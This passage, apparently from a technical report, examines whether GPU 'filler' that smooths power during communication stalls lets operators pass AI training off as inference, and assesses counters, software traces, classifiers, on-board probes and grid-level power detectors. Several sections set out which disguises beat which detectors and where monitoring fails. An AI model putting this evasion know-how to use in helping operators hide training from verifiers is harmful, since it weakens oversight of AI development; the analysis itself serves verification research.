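The measurement closest to the second row comes from a load generator that NVIDIA supplies for testing DCGM. On an A100, it performed about 253 trillion tensor-core operations per second. DCGM reported tensor activity of 0.93 and memory activity of 0.000, so a kernel can keep the tensor cores busy with almost no memory traffic. However, no training job was running, and the GPU was not exchanging data with others.

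An exchange creates HBM traffic because the GPU reads the data it sends from HBM and writes the data it receives there. Ardestani and colleagues report that each GPU at Meta's site has 100 GB/s of network bandwidth to other racks. Sending and receiving at that rate would move about 200 GB/s through HBM, or 2.5% of the roughly 8 TB/s that a GB200's memory can deliver. An exchange over NVLink can run at up to 900 GB/s in each direction and could use more than 20% of that memory bandwidth. A filled stall therefore shows almost no HBM traffic only when the GPU is waiting or when the slower network limits the exchange. For an NVLink exchange, a verifier should look for HBM traffic no greater than the exchange requires.

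NVLink counters may miss chip-to-chip traffic bound for another rack, because that traffic leaves through a network card. At Meta's site, the network cards connect to the CPU beside each GPU. A verifier would therefore need either the counters for the link between the GPU and its CPU, which GPM also provides, or readings from the network cards, which Nsight Systems can collect.

#### Could useful work look the same?

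Training jobs that overlap computation with communication often keep tensor cores busy during heavy chip-to-chip traffic, so only the lack of HBM traffic would be unusual. Large matrix multiplications come closest to this pattern because they reuse each number many times. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 1.1 trillion operations and moves a theoretical minimum of about 0.4 GB. At the speed of NVIDIA's test load, that minimum works out to 93 GB/s, or 6% of the A100's memory bandwidth.

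Real kernels fetch some data more than once, and much of the other work in a training pass does little arithmetic per byte it reads. A 100-millisecond reading would usually include some of that work. Low HBM traffic in one short sample is therefore weak evidence of filler. The same pattern at the same point in hundreds of successive iterations would be much stronger evidence, particularly if HBM traffic rose again whenever the exchange ended.

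Filler could still run without producing this pattern. Firefly and Oracle's program both use ordinary matrix multiplications, but neither company has published whether the data stays in on-chip cache. Matrices small enough to fit there would give nearly the same readings as Meta's kernel, while larger ones would add HBM traffic and look more like training compute. If NVIDIA's firmware holds up power without using units that the counters track, a stalled GPU would show low activity and high power. That mismatch should be easy to see against measurements from an H100-like chip without such a feature, where Wassermann and colleagues found a correlation with power of 0.95 for SM utilization and 0.79 for coarse NVML utilization. But NVIDIA's documentation does not explain how the power floor or the GB300's burner affects the counters.

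The table is also of little use for distinguishing prefill from training compute. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, mostly small image and language models, and calculated how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them, or 35%, the ratio fell within the range for training. Prefill in 32-bit arithmetic matched training almost exactly, while decode remained limited by memory. A verifier therefore cannot tell whether a chip is training from a single snapshot of tensor and memory activity, and has to look at how the readings change over time.

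### Traces in software

Filler also leaves traces outside the counters, some of which would be easier to recognise. Firefly and Oracle's program each appear as a second MPS client beside the training job. At a site where each GPU runs one customer's job, an inspector would want an explanation for an extra client that stayed connected throughout a run and produced no files or network traffic.

The probe in Oracle's program leaves a more distinctive trace. With the settings in Oracle's example, a server with eight GPUs would launch the same near-empty kernel at least 320,000 times a second from eight high-priority CPU threads. A useful program would have little reason to do this, so a list of kernel names and durations would probably reveal the probe within a second. Firefly has no such probe, but an inspector could notice its heavy CPU use.

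Meta's always-on kernel would be less noticeable, because a kernel trace might contain a single entry that lasts for much of the job. An inspector would have to examine the job's settings or the kernel's code. Firmware smoothing leaves only its settings as evidence, which an inspector could read through NVIDIA's management tools.

GPM's context-switch count could reveal filler that an operator ran as a separate process without MPS, because the count would rise with each filled stall. The count would probably not reveal Firefly or Oracle's program, which share a context with training.

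A kernel trace can miss filler, depending on its settings. Nsight Systems can trace every process that uses a machine's GPU, but according to NVIDIA, this covers only processes that the same user launched after the recording began. The trace would omit a filler process that was already running or that belonged to another account. To get a full list, an inspector would have to start the trace before the job, which requires the operator's cooperation and a restart of the job.

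### A classifier that uses only coarse readings

Rahman and Tajdari asked how well the readings that are easiest to collect could distinguish training, including training that someone had tried to disguise, from everything else. They recorded nine NVML signals once a second: GPU and memory utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, SM and memory clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of its server. None of these signals measures tensor-core activity or NVLink traffic.

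The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs used some kind of disguise. The largest runs used one server with eight GPUs and trained models of up to 70 billion parameters.

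The researchers cut the recordings into windows, mostly 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 features for each, including averages, measures of spread, and tests for rhythms that repeat over several seconds. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified each window as training or not with 98.2% accuracy. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy. When the researchers left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data and tested on that model, accuracy stayed above 99%.

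The classifier also had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so each GPU produces 5,760 windows a day. If the rate applied to every window separately, a GPU running permitted work all day would set off about 176 false alarms. A real monitoring system would have to combine many windows before raising an alarm, and neighbouring windows tend to be wrong together.

#### Disguised training

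The test of disguises was a five-round contest. In each round, one side invented new ways to hide training and the other retrained the classifier on them. The contest produced 20 families of disguise, which changed how heavily the job used the GPU, reduced its memory use, imitated other programs, mixed training with inference, or spread the work over several GPUs.

Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. The harder test withheld one whole family from its training data and then measured how often it detected that family:

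| Withheld disguise | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Mean of the 18 families designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| Families that used several GPUs | 99.6–100% |
| Hardest of those 18 families | 59% |
| Two families designed with full access to an earlier classifier | 43% and 87% |

The 95.2% figure gives each family equal weight, but real cheaters would choose the disguise that worked best, so it does not estimate how often they would be caught. The 43% figure is for fine-tuning that updates only a small number of parameters and is heavily diluted with other work, which is far from a frontier training run. The results for several GPUs are closer to what an agreement on large training runs would need, though they come from a single server, which is a small test of a site with tens of thousands of GPUs.

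Rahman and Tajdari say the classifier did well for several GPUs partly because it learned to recognise NVLink traffic. The classifier had no NVLink readings, so it must have relied on side effects, such as changes in power or utilization while GPUs exchanged data, and filler changes some of those side effects.

#### Where filler fits

No strategy in the study filled communication stalls with computation. The padding strategies do the opposite of filler by inserting idle time, which lowers mean power and creates new gaps. The interleaving strategies are more similar to filler because they put other work between pieces of training, but their purpose was to make the combined workload look like a different program. The unmodified classifier detected interleaving in only about a third of cases, though a version trained on other disguises detected it in all of them.

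The researchers also did not test custom GPU kernels. They built all their disguises in PyTorch, whereas a filler like Meta's issues tensor-core instructions directly. Their jobs ran on at most eight GPUs with fast links, so the long stalls that occur in large clusters were probably rare.

As a rough prediction, filler might lower the SM clock in addition to affecting power and temperature. It should leave the amount of memory in use and PCIe traffic almost unchanged. If the filler stays in registers, memory utilization should also barely change. The deployed version of the classifier first separates AI work from everything else, then separates training from inference. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power and memory and relies on the shapes and rhythms of the signals. Flattening the power signal would remove some of the evidence this stage uses, but the rhythms in memory use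 and data transfer might survive.

With one reading per second, the classifier could not have followed power swings within a one-second iteration, even without filler. Its success must come largely from slower patterns, which filler may not affect. The study also did not include inference servers that handle requests from many users at once, which is probably the workload the operator of a large inference site would declare.

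### The cost of more detail

WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues presented in 2026, instead reads detailed counters for each kernel. Rahman and Tajdari report that it uses Nsight Compute to collect 24 counters, identifies types of inference workload with 87–93% accuracy, and adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. WAVE's accuracy is not comparable with that of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, because WAVE distinguishes types of inference while their classifier separates training from other work.

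NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* for Nsight Compute explains why collecting performance counters can be slow. The GPU can collect only a limited number of counters at a time, so in its usual mode the tool runs each kernel several times and reads a different group on each pass. It saves the memory the kernel can access before the first pass, then restores whatever the kernel changed before each later pass.

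This method is slow, and it would also change the behavior a verifier wants to observe. In its usual mode, Nsight Compute runs kernels one at a time, so filler would no longer run alongside the communication it normally accompanies. With an overhead like WAVE's, a one-second iteration would take 13 to 54 seconds, and the stalls would no longer have their normal length. Every other GPU in the job would also have to wait.

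Per-kernel profiling might still help with a single inspection. An inspector could profile the operator's filler alone on one GPU and record how much arithmetic and memory traffic it produces. The inspector could then use faster counters to check whether activity during the real job's stalls matched that recording. Nobody has published a test of this procedure.

### Whether the readings can be trusted

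All of these tools run on the operator's machine and get their readings through its driver and firmware. Reading the detailed counters requires administrator rights, which also let the holder change the software that passes the readings on. Even an honest operator may interrupt the record, because developer tools can conflict with DCGM. NVIDIA provides a command that pauses DCGM's counters to avoid this, and DCGM then returns blank values for every GPU that the same monitoring service covers. A verifier could not tell from a blank whether an engineer was debugging a job or someone was hiding something.

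For a cloud provider checking its customers, the problem is smaller. The provider controls the host machine, and the customer controls only the software running inside a rented part of it. An outside verifier checking a company that owns its chips has no such advantage. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the chips would then need three protections:

- **A protected reading path.** The monitoring program has to obtain counter values from a source that the operator's software cannot alter, such as a secure area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware.
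- **Signed readings.** A key built into the hardware signs each reading before it leaves the machine. The signature also has to cover a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the operator cannot send an old recording of permitted work.
- **Verified monitoring software.** The hardware checks the program and its classifier when they start, so that the operator cannot replace them with a version that approves everything.

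Their 98.2% accuracy assumes all three are in place, and they describe building them as an unsolved problem. They cite one alternative, by Monfared and colleagues (2026), who look for signs of training in timing and memory behaviour that remain informative even if the operator controls both the host and the GPU.

A meter outside the chip can partly check the power readings the chip reports. Rahman and Tajdari connected a smart plug to a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 and compared its readings with NVML's. For undisguised workloads, power at the wall rose by 0.97 W for every additional watt that NVML reported, with a typical error of 38 W. That error is too large for the meter to detect filler, but the meter would catch a power reading that was off by half.

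Power measured at the plug also reflected work that the GPU's readings missed. Undisguised AI and scientific workloads drew 68–80 W more at the plug than the GPU reported, and several disguises that kept the CPU busy drew 180–230 W more. The control loops in Firefly and Oracle's program also use the CPU, so they might cause a similar excess at the server's power supply, though it would probably be much smaller relative to the power of eight data-centre GPUs.

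## What remains in the power signal after filling

Using a power meter outside the chip does not require trusting the chip's performance counters. Filler flattens the trace the meter records, but not completely, because no filler matches the training job's power exactly or starts the instant the job stalls. This mismatch repeats every iteration, leaving a weak periodic signal at the iteration rate. A short calculation gives the signal's strength, but nobody has measured whether a detector would find it at a real site.

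### The spectrum of a repeating dip

Any repeating signal is a sum of sine waves. The fundamental has the signal's own repetition rate, and the harmonics have whole multiples of it. Suppose a GPU's power drops by *A* watts for τ seconds in every iteration of *T* seconds. With *t* = 0 at the middle of the dip, the amplitude of the fundamental is

(2/*T*) ∫ *A* cos(2π*t*/*T*) d*t*, taken from −τ/2 to τ/2, which equals (2*A*/π) · sin(πτ/*T*).

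Harmonic *n* has an amplitude of (2*A*/*n*π) · |sin(*n*πτ/*T*)|. Chaudhary and colleagues use an equivalent formula to calculate how strongly a training job drives oscillations in the grid.

The table applies it to the GPU from the earlier energy example, which draws 1,000 W while computing and 300 W during a 0.2-second stall every second.

| | Depth of dip | Length of dip | Fundamental, one GPU | Fundamental, 50,000 GPUs in perfect step | Whole fluctuation (RMS), one GPU |
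|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 700 W | 0.2 s | 262 W | 13 MW | 280 W |
| Filler holds 800 W | 200 W | 0.2 s | 75 W | 3.7 MW | 80 W |
| Filler holds 1,000 W after a 5 ms delay | 700 W | 0.005 s | 7 W | 350 kW | 49 W |

Complete filling after a 5-millisecond delay cuts the fundamental by a factor of 37 but the whole fluctuation by a factor of less than 6, because the short dip that remains spreads its energy over a wide range of frequencies. The fundamental carries 44% of the variance of the unfilled dip but only 1% of the variance of the 5-millisecond dip, whose first 20 harmonics all have an amplitude of about 7 W.

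The 7 W figure is optimistic because it is based on filler that draws exactly as much power as the computation. If the filler drew 19 W too much or too little for the whole stall, that error alone would produce a 7 W fundamental. Firefly also has to pause its filler to find out whether training has resumed. If it paused for 1 millisecond every 50 milliseconds, and power fell all the way each time, three pauses in the stall would raise the fundamental from 7 W to between 10 and 11 W.

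A site can meet its grid company's limit and still have a clear rhythm in its power signal. Southern Company caps the power swing at 10 MW in each 0.1 Hz step between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of the evidence behind models of large computing loads. If the cap applies to the amplitude of each component, the 13 MW line exceeds the cap, but the 3.7 MW line is well below it. An operator who only wants to satisfy the grid company has no reason to reduce the line further.

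### Between the GPU and the meter

The 350 kW figure is based on 50,000 GPUs dipping at exactly the same moment. Ardestani and colleagues found offsets of milliseconds between GPUs in synchronous training. If the offsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, they multiply the amplitude of the site's total power at frequency *f* by exp(−2π²*f*²*s*²). With *s* = 5 milliseconds, the total loses 0.05% of its amplitude at 1 Hz, 18% at 20 Hz and over 99% at 100 Hz, so millisecond offsets remove the upper harmonics but barely change the fundamental.

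Larger offsets can matter when iterations are short. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) added power logs from real training jobs to recordings of campus electricity networks to test whether grid measurements could reveal small hidden clusters. Spreading copies of a job over ±0.3 seconds changed the detection rate by at most 10 percentage points. Those jobs took 10 to 16 seconds per iteration, but the same spread would halve the amplitude of a line at 1 Hz.

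The power supplies also smooth the signal. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that a server's power supply holds its input current for one or two cycles of the mains, so changes in a facility's power take at least about 50 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond dip therefore appears at the rack input as a longer, shallower one. This hardly affects the fundamental, which for a short dip depends only on the missing energy. A 700 W dip of 5 milliseconds leaves out 3.5 joules, and the amplitude at 1 Hz stays at about 7 W whether the supply spreads that energy over 5 milliseconds or 50. Storage that spread it over the whole iteration would remove the 1 Hz line. Parshall calculates that a power floor combined with the 65 joules of storage per GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 racks could cover the brief drops that remain when filler takes 25 to 100 milliseconds to react.

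The meter's averaging also affects how much of a 1 Hz line appears in the readings. A one-second average, as in Meta's rack readings, removes the line completely. A half-second average keeps 64% of it, so a 350 kW line would read as about 220 kW. A tenth-of-a-second average keeps 98%.

The remaining signal must stand out against everything else behind the meter. This is easier at larger sites, because a synchronous line grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, while unrelated fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. If each of 50,000 GPUs fluctuated independently by 50 W, the total would fluctuate by only about 11 kW (50 W × √50,000), far less than the 350 kW line.

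Fluctuations that the GPUs share do not shrink in this way. The power a synchronous job draws while computing can vary from one iteration to the next on every GPU at once, and other jobs may have their own cycles. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) examines several training jobs with cycles near 1 Hz and a combined average demand of about 15 MW. Starting them at random times cut the standard deviation of their total power from 0.93 to 0.55 MW, because some jobs' dips coincided with other jobs' peaks. The spectrum of the total power still had a peak near 1 Hz.

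### A probe on the board

A verifier can avoid most of this smoothing and dilution by measuring at the GPU. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces at about 10 million readings per second. The traces covered 17 open language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU.

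The classifier first separates AI work from everything else, then separates training from inference. It uses 30 features that do not depend on how much current the GPU draws, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and the fraction of time the GPU is quiet. On models it had not been trained on, it correctly identified training, inference and non-AI work 97% of the time. Reducing the very high sampling rate to 38,000 readings per second still gave about 95% accuracy, because nearly all the useful content lay below 20 kHz.

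The parameter update was the most recognizable part of training. Memory speed probably limits this step, so the GPU draws less power than in the forward and backward passes. Inference has no equivalent step.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways, which slowed training by 28–69% in the examples they report. They trained the classifier on three kinds of disguise and tested it on the fourth:

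| Disguise withheld from the classifier | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Three of the four kinds | at least 99% |
| Fine-tuning of a small part of the model, diluted with inference | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule that looks for the dip at each update | at least 98% |

They set the added rule's threshold so that none of their recordings of ordinary inference or non-AI work would trigger it. The lack of extra false alarms on those recordings follows from that choice, so it is little evidence that other workloads wouldn't trigger the rule. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since used a similar probe to compare a GPU's current with recordings of its declared work.

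The 97% and the results for disguises do not apply directly to filler. The recordings come from a single GPU, which has no other GPUs to wait for, so they contain none of the communication stalls that filler covers. The probe also does not respond below 34 Hz, so it cannot measure a line at 1 Hz.

It could still pick up the brief drop before filler starts. If power changes instantly, filler that starts after 5 milliseconds leaves the fluctuation above 34 Hz about as strong as it was without filler. Sudden changes in power produce these high frequencies, and delayed filler still leaves one sudden drop and one sudden rise in every iteration. Real changes take some time, which would weaken the highest frequencies with or without filler. Filler that holds the GPU at 800 W from the start of the stall would leave about 8% of the original signal power above 34 Hz, because each change is only 200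 W.

Filler could also affect the dip in power at the parameter update. Meta's always-on kernel can use the tensor cores whenever training leaves them free, which may include the update. Firefly starts only when few thread blocks are active, and the update may keep too many active for it to start. Both predictions follow from the published designs, and a power recording from one GPU in a multi-GPU job would be enough to test them.

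### A tracker for the facility meter

A meter on a rack or a whole site gives far fewer readings, so a detector there has to rely on the iteration rate. That rate drifts, because an overheating GPU or a congested link can slow the whole job for seconds or hours. A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency then fails. Kimpson and colleagues designed a tracker that follows the line as it moves:

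1. Divide a five-minute power recording into overlapping 16-second frames, and calculate the spectrum of each frame between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
2. Divide the power at each frequency by the frame's median over that band, and take the logarithm. A line stands out as a high value.
3. Find the path from frame to frame with the highest total, after subtracting one unit for every 0.0625 Hz by which the path moves between neighbouring frames.
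4. Divide the total by the number of frames, and report training if the result exceeds a threshold.

The Viterbi algorithm finds the best path in step 3 without trying every path. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without the main training run would exceed it.

All the recordings came from a model of a data centre's power use. One large job accounts for 90% of the peak workload power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison case, inference replaces the large job. At 20 readings per second, the tracker detected every undisguised run when the iteration rate was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% at the largest drift. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rate but only 23% with a moderate drift.

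A much slower meter also worked. Detection stayed near 100% at two readings per second but fell to 33% at one. Detection was 94% with power averaged over half a second and 32% with it averaged over a full second. The result for two readings per second depends on the simulated meter having no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to record. Frequencies above 1 Hz therefore reappear as lower ones, where the tracker finds them. A meter with such a filter would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole band.

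Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising training, each on its own. The tracker detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each iteration. The strongest form of this disguise caused the tracker to miss 73% of five-minute recordings, but a test that combined a whole day's recordings still detected 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small-scale experiment, training this way needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

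#### The simulated test of filled stalls

One of the eight disguises closely resembles filler. It raises the power during each stall by a chosen fraction of the gap between the stall level and the computing level, from none of the gap to all of it. The tracker detected every run at every setting, including when the gap was completely filled.

This result is plausible for partial filling. The model's dips average 30% of the job's peak power before filling. A filler like Meta's might leave a dip of about 20%, which would mean it fills a third of the gap. The remaining dip still repeats in every iteration.

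Complete filling removes the dip from the model, so its result needs a different explanation. The model draws a new computing level at random for each iteration, with a standard deviation of 5% of peak power, and complete filling holds power at that level through the stall. The filled trace is therefore a staircase of random steps, each one iteration long. Its spectrum is strongest at low frequencies and falls towards zero at the iteration rate, with no line there.

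The tracker compares each frequency with the median of its band, so a steeply sloping spectrum can score as highly as one with a spectral line. For one-second iterations, the staircase's power at the bottom of the band is about 16 times the median. The natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.8, which is above the tracker's threshold of about 0.9. The simulated inference has a nearly flat spectrum over the same band, so it does not set off the alarm.

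The tracker therefore probably detected the slope in the filled traces, not the rhythm of training. The slope could be a useful clue if real jobs vary this way from one iteration to the next and real inference doesn't have a similar slope. The simulation assumes both conditions, so it can't establish either. It also fills each stall immediately, so its traces have none of the brief drops that a delayed filler leaves. No one has realistically tested whether a completely filled stall can be detected at a facility meter.

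### Evidence from real grids

Parshall's tests show how much a real background can change a detector's performance. One logged job was a fine-tuning run on 16 H100s, with iterations of about 10 seconds. The GPUs' power swung by about 2.4 kW, which was 21–22% of their total but only about 9% of the cluster's estimated load at the meter, which includes cooling and other equipment.

Detection depended heavily on how the cluster was wired. Most commercial power lines carry three phases on separate wires. When the cluster ran on a single phase, a detector could compare that phase with the other two and cancel much of the background. It then found the job in every hour, both at a building's main meter and at a larger campus meter. When the load was spread evenly over the three phases, the detector found the same job clearly more often than it raised false alarms in only one set of tests, where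 it found the job in 32% of hours. A large AI site would normally spread its load over all three phases, but it would also draw a much larger share of the power measured at its own meter.

The obstacle was hour-to-hour change in the load's ordinary fluctuations, not instrument noise. Two ordinary meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load when averaged over 8 seconds or more, and the fluctuations were at least 20 times larger than that. With a textbook threshold that assumes constant background fluctuations, 0.12 of 120 hours at one site should have had false alarms, but between 37 and 110 did. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that the 1% false-alarm rate in the facility simulation could fail in the same way at a real site unless the verifier sets the threshold from that site's own recordings.

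Parshall also calculated what filler would leave of the 10-second rhythm:

| Filler's reaction time | Share of the line that remains |
|---|---|
| 25 ms | 0.8% |
| 100 ms | 3.1% |
| 1 s | 31% |

The formula for a repeating dip gives the same percentages as ratios of amplitude. On a network at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with the cluster on one phase, the detector needed 20–24% of the job's original swing to find it in 80% of hours. That was the smallest swing it could find that often in any of the tests. Filler that reacted in 100 milliseconds would therefore leave a line several times too weak for this detector, while filler that took a second would leave one strong enough to find. Parshall stresses that nobody has measured any of this at a real installation.

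Mishra, Delaree and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift*, analysed recordings from a 100 MW AI training load served by Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. Phasor measurement units, which grid companies use to record voltage and current with precise timestamps, took 30 readings a second. The spectrum of the current had peaks at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz, as a training job with 2.5-second iterations would produce. Cheerla and Yogarathnam note that the utility first mistook the 0.4 Hz cycle for a stability problem in the grid.

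On 22 July both lines disappeared. Mishra and colleagues explain that such sites often change their jobs and training settings, and that their behavior on the grid can change completely every few days. Switching on filler could also make the lines disappear, as could the end of a job. The recording alone is not enough to tell which of these happened, and the paper does not mention whether the site used filler.

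A controlled comparison would settle most of these questions. An operator would run the same large job with filler on and off, then run ordinary inference on the same machines. Instruments would record power simultaneously at the GPUs, the racks and the site's grid connection. Parshall recommends at least 100 readings per second on each phase to capture drops of 25 to 100 milliseconds. Capturing a 5-millisecond drop would require a faster instrument close to the GPU. The recordings would have to last days so that a verifier could set the threshold on one period and count false alarms in another. Kimpson and colleagues plan to record training on many GPUs with an external meter but do not yet have the hardware.

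A cheaper first step would be to use recordings that utilities already hold. These contain thirty readings a second, which is ample for measuring a spectral line near 1 Hz. If the operator of a site like Dominion's disclosed when its filler was running, an analyst could compare the line's strength before and after each time the filler was switched on or off during the same job.

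## Whether filler can make training pass for inference

Filler weakens one sign of training, the power dip that repeats in every iteration. Nobody has published a test of whether a production filler also gives a training job the signs of inference.

Whether filler can make training pass for inference depends on what the verifier checks. If the verifier clears every site that lacks the rhythm of training, the operator only has to remove that rhythm. If the verifier expects the site to behave like the inference service in its declaration, a flat power trace is not enough, because memory traffic, network traffic and changes over the day would also have to match that service.

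### What an inference service looks like

Prefill and decode load a GPU differently because they do different amounts of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic. According to *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026), an H200 can perform about 206 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from HBM. Prefill uses each parameter for every token of the prompt, so a long prompt needs more than 206 operations per byte. Decode for a single user fetches each parameter to produce just one token. A 16-bit parameter is two bytes and needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the ratio is about one operation per byte. Serving software raises the ratio by decoding for many users at once, but it would need roughly 200 simultaneous requests to reach 206 operations per byte, even ignoring the memory traffic for each user's stored context.

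The two stages therefore draw different amounts of power. *RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip designed for decode, reports that an H100 drew 90% of its TDP in prefill. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips, puts decode at roughly 50–60% of TDP on the A100 and H100. In a test by *AIMeter* (2025) on an A800, prefill peaked nearly 90 W above decode, and its power fluctuated more. Load affects power as much as the stage does. *The 1/W Law* (2026) cites measurements in which an H100 drew 300 W (43% of TDP) with one request in progress and 600 W (86%) with 128.

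The balance between prefill and decode depends on what users ask for. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to one commercial platform in the year to April 2026. Users sent about 14 tokens for every token they received. The two stages need similar amounts of arithmetic per token, so prefill would account for about 93% of the arithmetic if the platform processed every prompt from scratch. The true share is lower because the platform stores and reuses its work on prompts that begin the same way. Decode still accounted for most of users' waiting time. Over the year, prompts became longer and answers shorter, which makes prefill more important.

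Demand follows users' schedules. On this platform, it peaked in the afternoon and evening, Universal Time, and fell overnight and at weekends. Requests arrive much less regularly over shorter periods. *ServeGen* (2025), which covers billions of requests at a large cloud provider, found bursts too complex for any single random process to describe. *Prism* (2025) examined four other sets of records and found that the request rate for an individual model was hard to predict from the previous day's rate.

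An inference service usually runs many copies of a model, called replicas, on separate groups of chips. The chips within a replica exchange data constantly, but each replica handles its own requests and sends little data to the others. In training, the replicas have to combine their gradients in every iteration.

### Training, filled training and inference compared

Nobody has recorded a training job with filler and an inference service using the same instruments, so the middle column below is inferred from the filler designs and calculations in earlier sections.

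| | Ordinary training | Filled training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | A deep dip in every iteration, often about once a second | A weak line at the same rate, or brief drops before filler starts | Usually irregular; regular in some batch work |
| Mean power | High | Higher | About half of TDP in decode, near TDP in prefill; rises with load |
| Memory traffic | Moderate; low in many stalls | Almost unchanged if the filler stays in registers | High relative to arithmetic in decode; moderate in prefill |
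| Chip-to-chip traffic | Gradients pass between replicas in every iteration | Unchanged | Heavy within a replica, very light between replicas |
| Response to demand | None | None | Follows users by hour and day until the servers are full |

Filler brings training closer to inference only in the first row. It moves training's mean power further from inference's. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, inference averages 50% of its peak power and training about 90%, which complete filling raises to 100%. But mean power is weak evidence by itself, because a busy prefill server also runs close to its limit.

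A verifier could better distinguish training from inference by energy use if it knew how many tokens a site had processed. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much energy per token as a forward pass alone. Filler would widen the gap. The verifier would need a token count it can trust, and would have to allow for decode, which uses much more energy per operation than prefill when few requests run together.

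### How cheap imitation could be

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the operator is a well-resourced state trying to deceive inspectors. They think the operator could probably disguise synchronized power changes "with small performance penalties". They also think a state could accept a 20% loss in training efficiency to make its chip utilization resemble that of inference.

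Results from the filler systems published since then support the estimate for power changes. Meta and Microsoft, neither of which was trying to deceive anyone, both report slowdowns of under 5%.

The power draw of a large inference service may also look flat for seconds or minutes. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a single inference replica, whose power fluctuates by about 40% of its peak. The fluctuations of independent replicas partly cancel, so the total for 1,000 replicas would fluctuate by only about 1.3% of peak. Someone watching a site meter for an hour might see little difference between a training job with effective filler and a steady, prefill-heavy inference service.

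That is a good argument against relying on one slow power meter, but it does not show that training could imitate inference in other kinds of evidence without slowing down much. Scher and Thiergart were giving expert judgments, not experimental results, and their examples do not include filler. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training far more than the published filler systems did.

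### Flat power over a whole day

Over a day, the fluctuations of different replicas no longer cancel, because users in the same region wake, work and sleep at similar times. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured servers with four H100s each and used the results to simulate a year at a 1 MW inference site, with daily and weekly request patterns from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

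| Average share of servers in use | Mean power | Peak power divided by mean | Requests left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 MW | 1.79 | None |
| 40% | 0.39 MW | 2.04 | None |
| 60% | 0.53 MW | 1.52 | About 3% |
| 80% | 0.66 MW | 1.21 | About 15% |

Power rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. The pattern faded at 80% use because the servers were often full, but at that level the site failed to answer about one request in seven. A company with paying customers would normally add servers before that happened. Even at 80% use, the standard deviation of the power was about 20% of the mean, far more than a training job with filler should show between interruptions.

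The argument is weaker for a busy server. In the measurements, a server's average power levelled off near 2.8 kW at 25 prompts per second. The argument is weaker still for batch inference, where the operator has a large stock of work and no user is waiting. The operator can process documents or run model evaluations overnight, keeping the servers full without turning users away.

Power draw that stays flat all day is suspicious at a site that declares a chat service, but not at one that declares batch work. At the chat site, a verifier could compare hourly power draw with the number of requests. Varying the filler to imitate a daily cycle would not help the operator much, because filler can change power only during the stalls, and training would still draw high power the rest of the time.

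### Whether imitating memory traffic would slow training

Register-only filler lacks the heavy memory traffic of decode. An operator could add memory traffic to the filler, but this might compete with training for bandwidth.

That objection is weak during a stall. *RPU* found that an H100 used only 32% of its peak memory bandwidth in decode spread over several GPUs. An exchange over NVLink at the H100's full 900 GB/s, counting both directions, would use about 27% of its 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth, leaving about 41% free. An exchange over a slower network would use less, and a GPU that is only waiting for others uses almost none.

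Filler is more likely to compete with training in three situations. If it imitates a service that decodes for many users on each GPU, it may need far more than 32% of the memory bandwidth. If it yields late, it would overlap with the next forward pass. If it runs during the parameter update, it would slow a step that memory speed probably already limits. Nobody has measured any of these effects with filler.

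A better argument against imitating decode is that filler can only add activity. Training keeps the tensor cores busy for most of each iteration, while *AIMeter* found that their activity was often low in decode. Filling the stalls with memory traffic would not change the forward and backward passes. To make those resemble decode, the operator would have to slow the training itself.

Imitating decode also makes it harder to flatten the power draw. If memory-heavy filler drew 55% of TDP, as decode does on an H100, and training drew close to 100%, power would still dip by almost half in every stall. Filler that used the tensor cores and memory together could draw more, but its counters would resemble those of prefill or ordinary training.

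### Traffic between replicas

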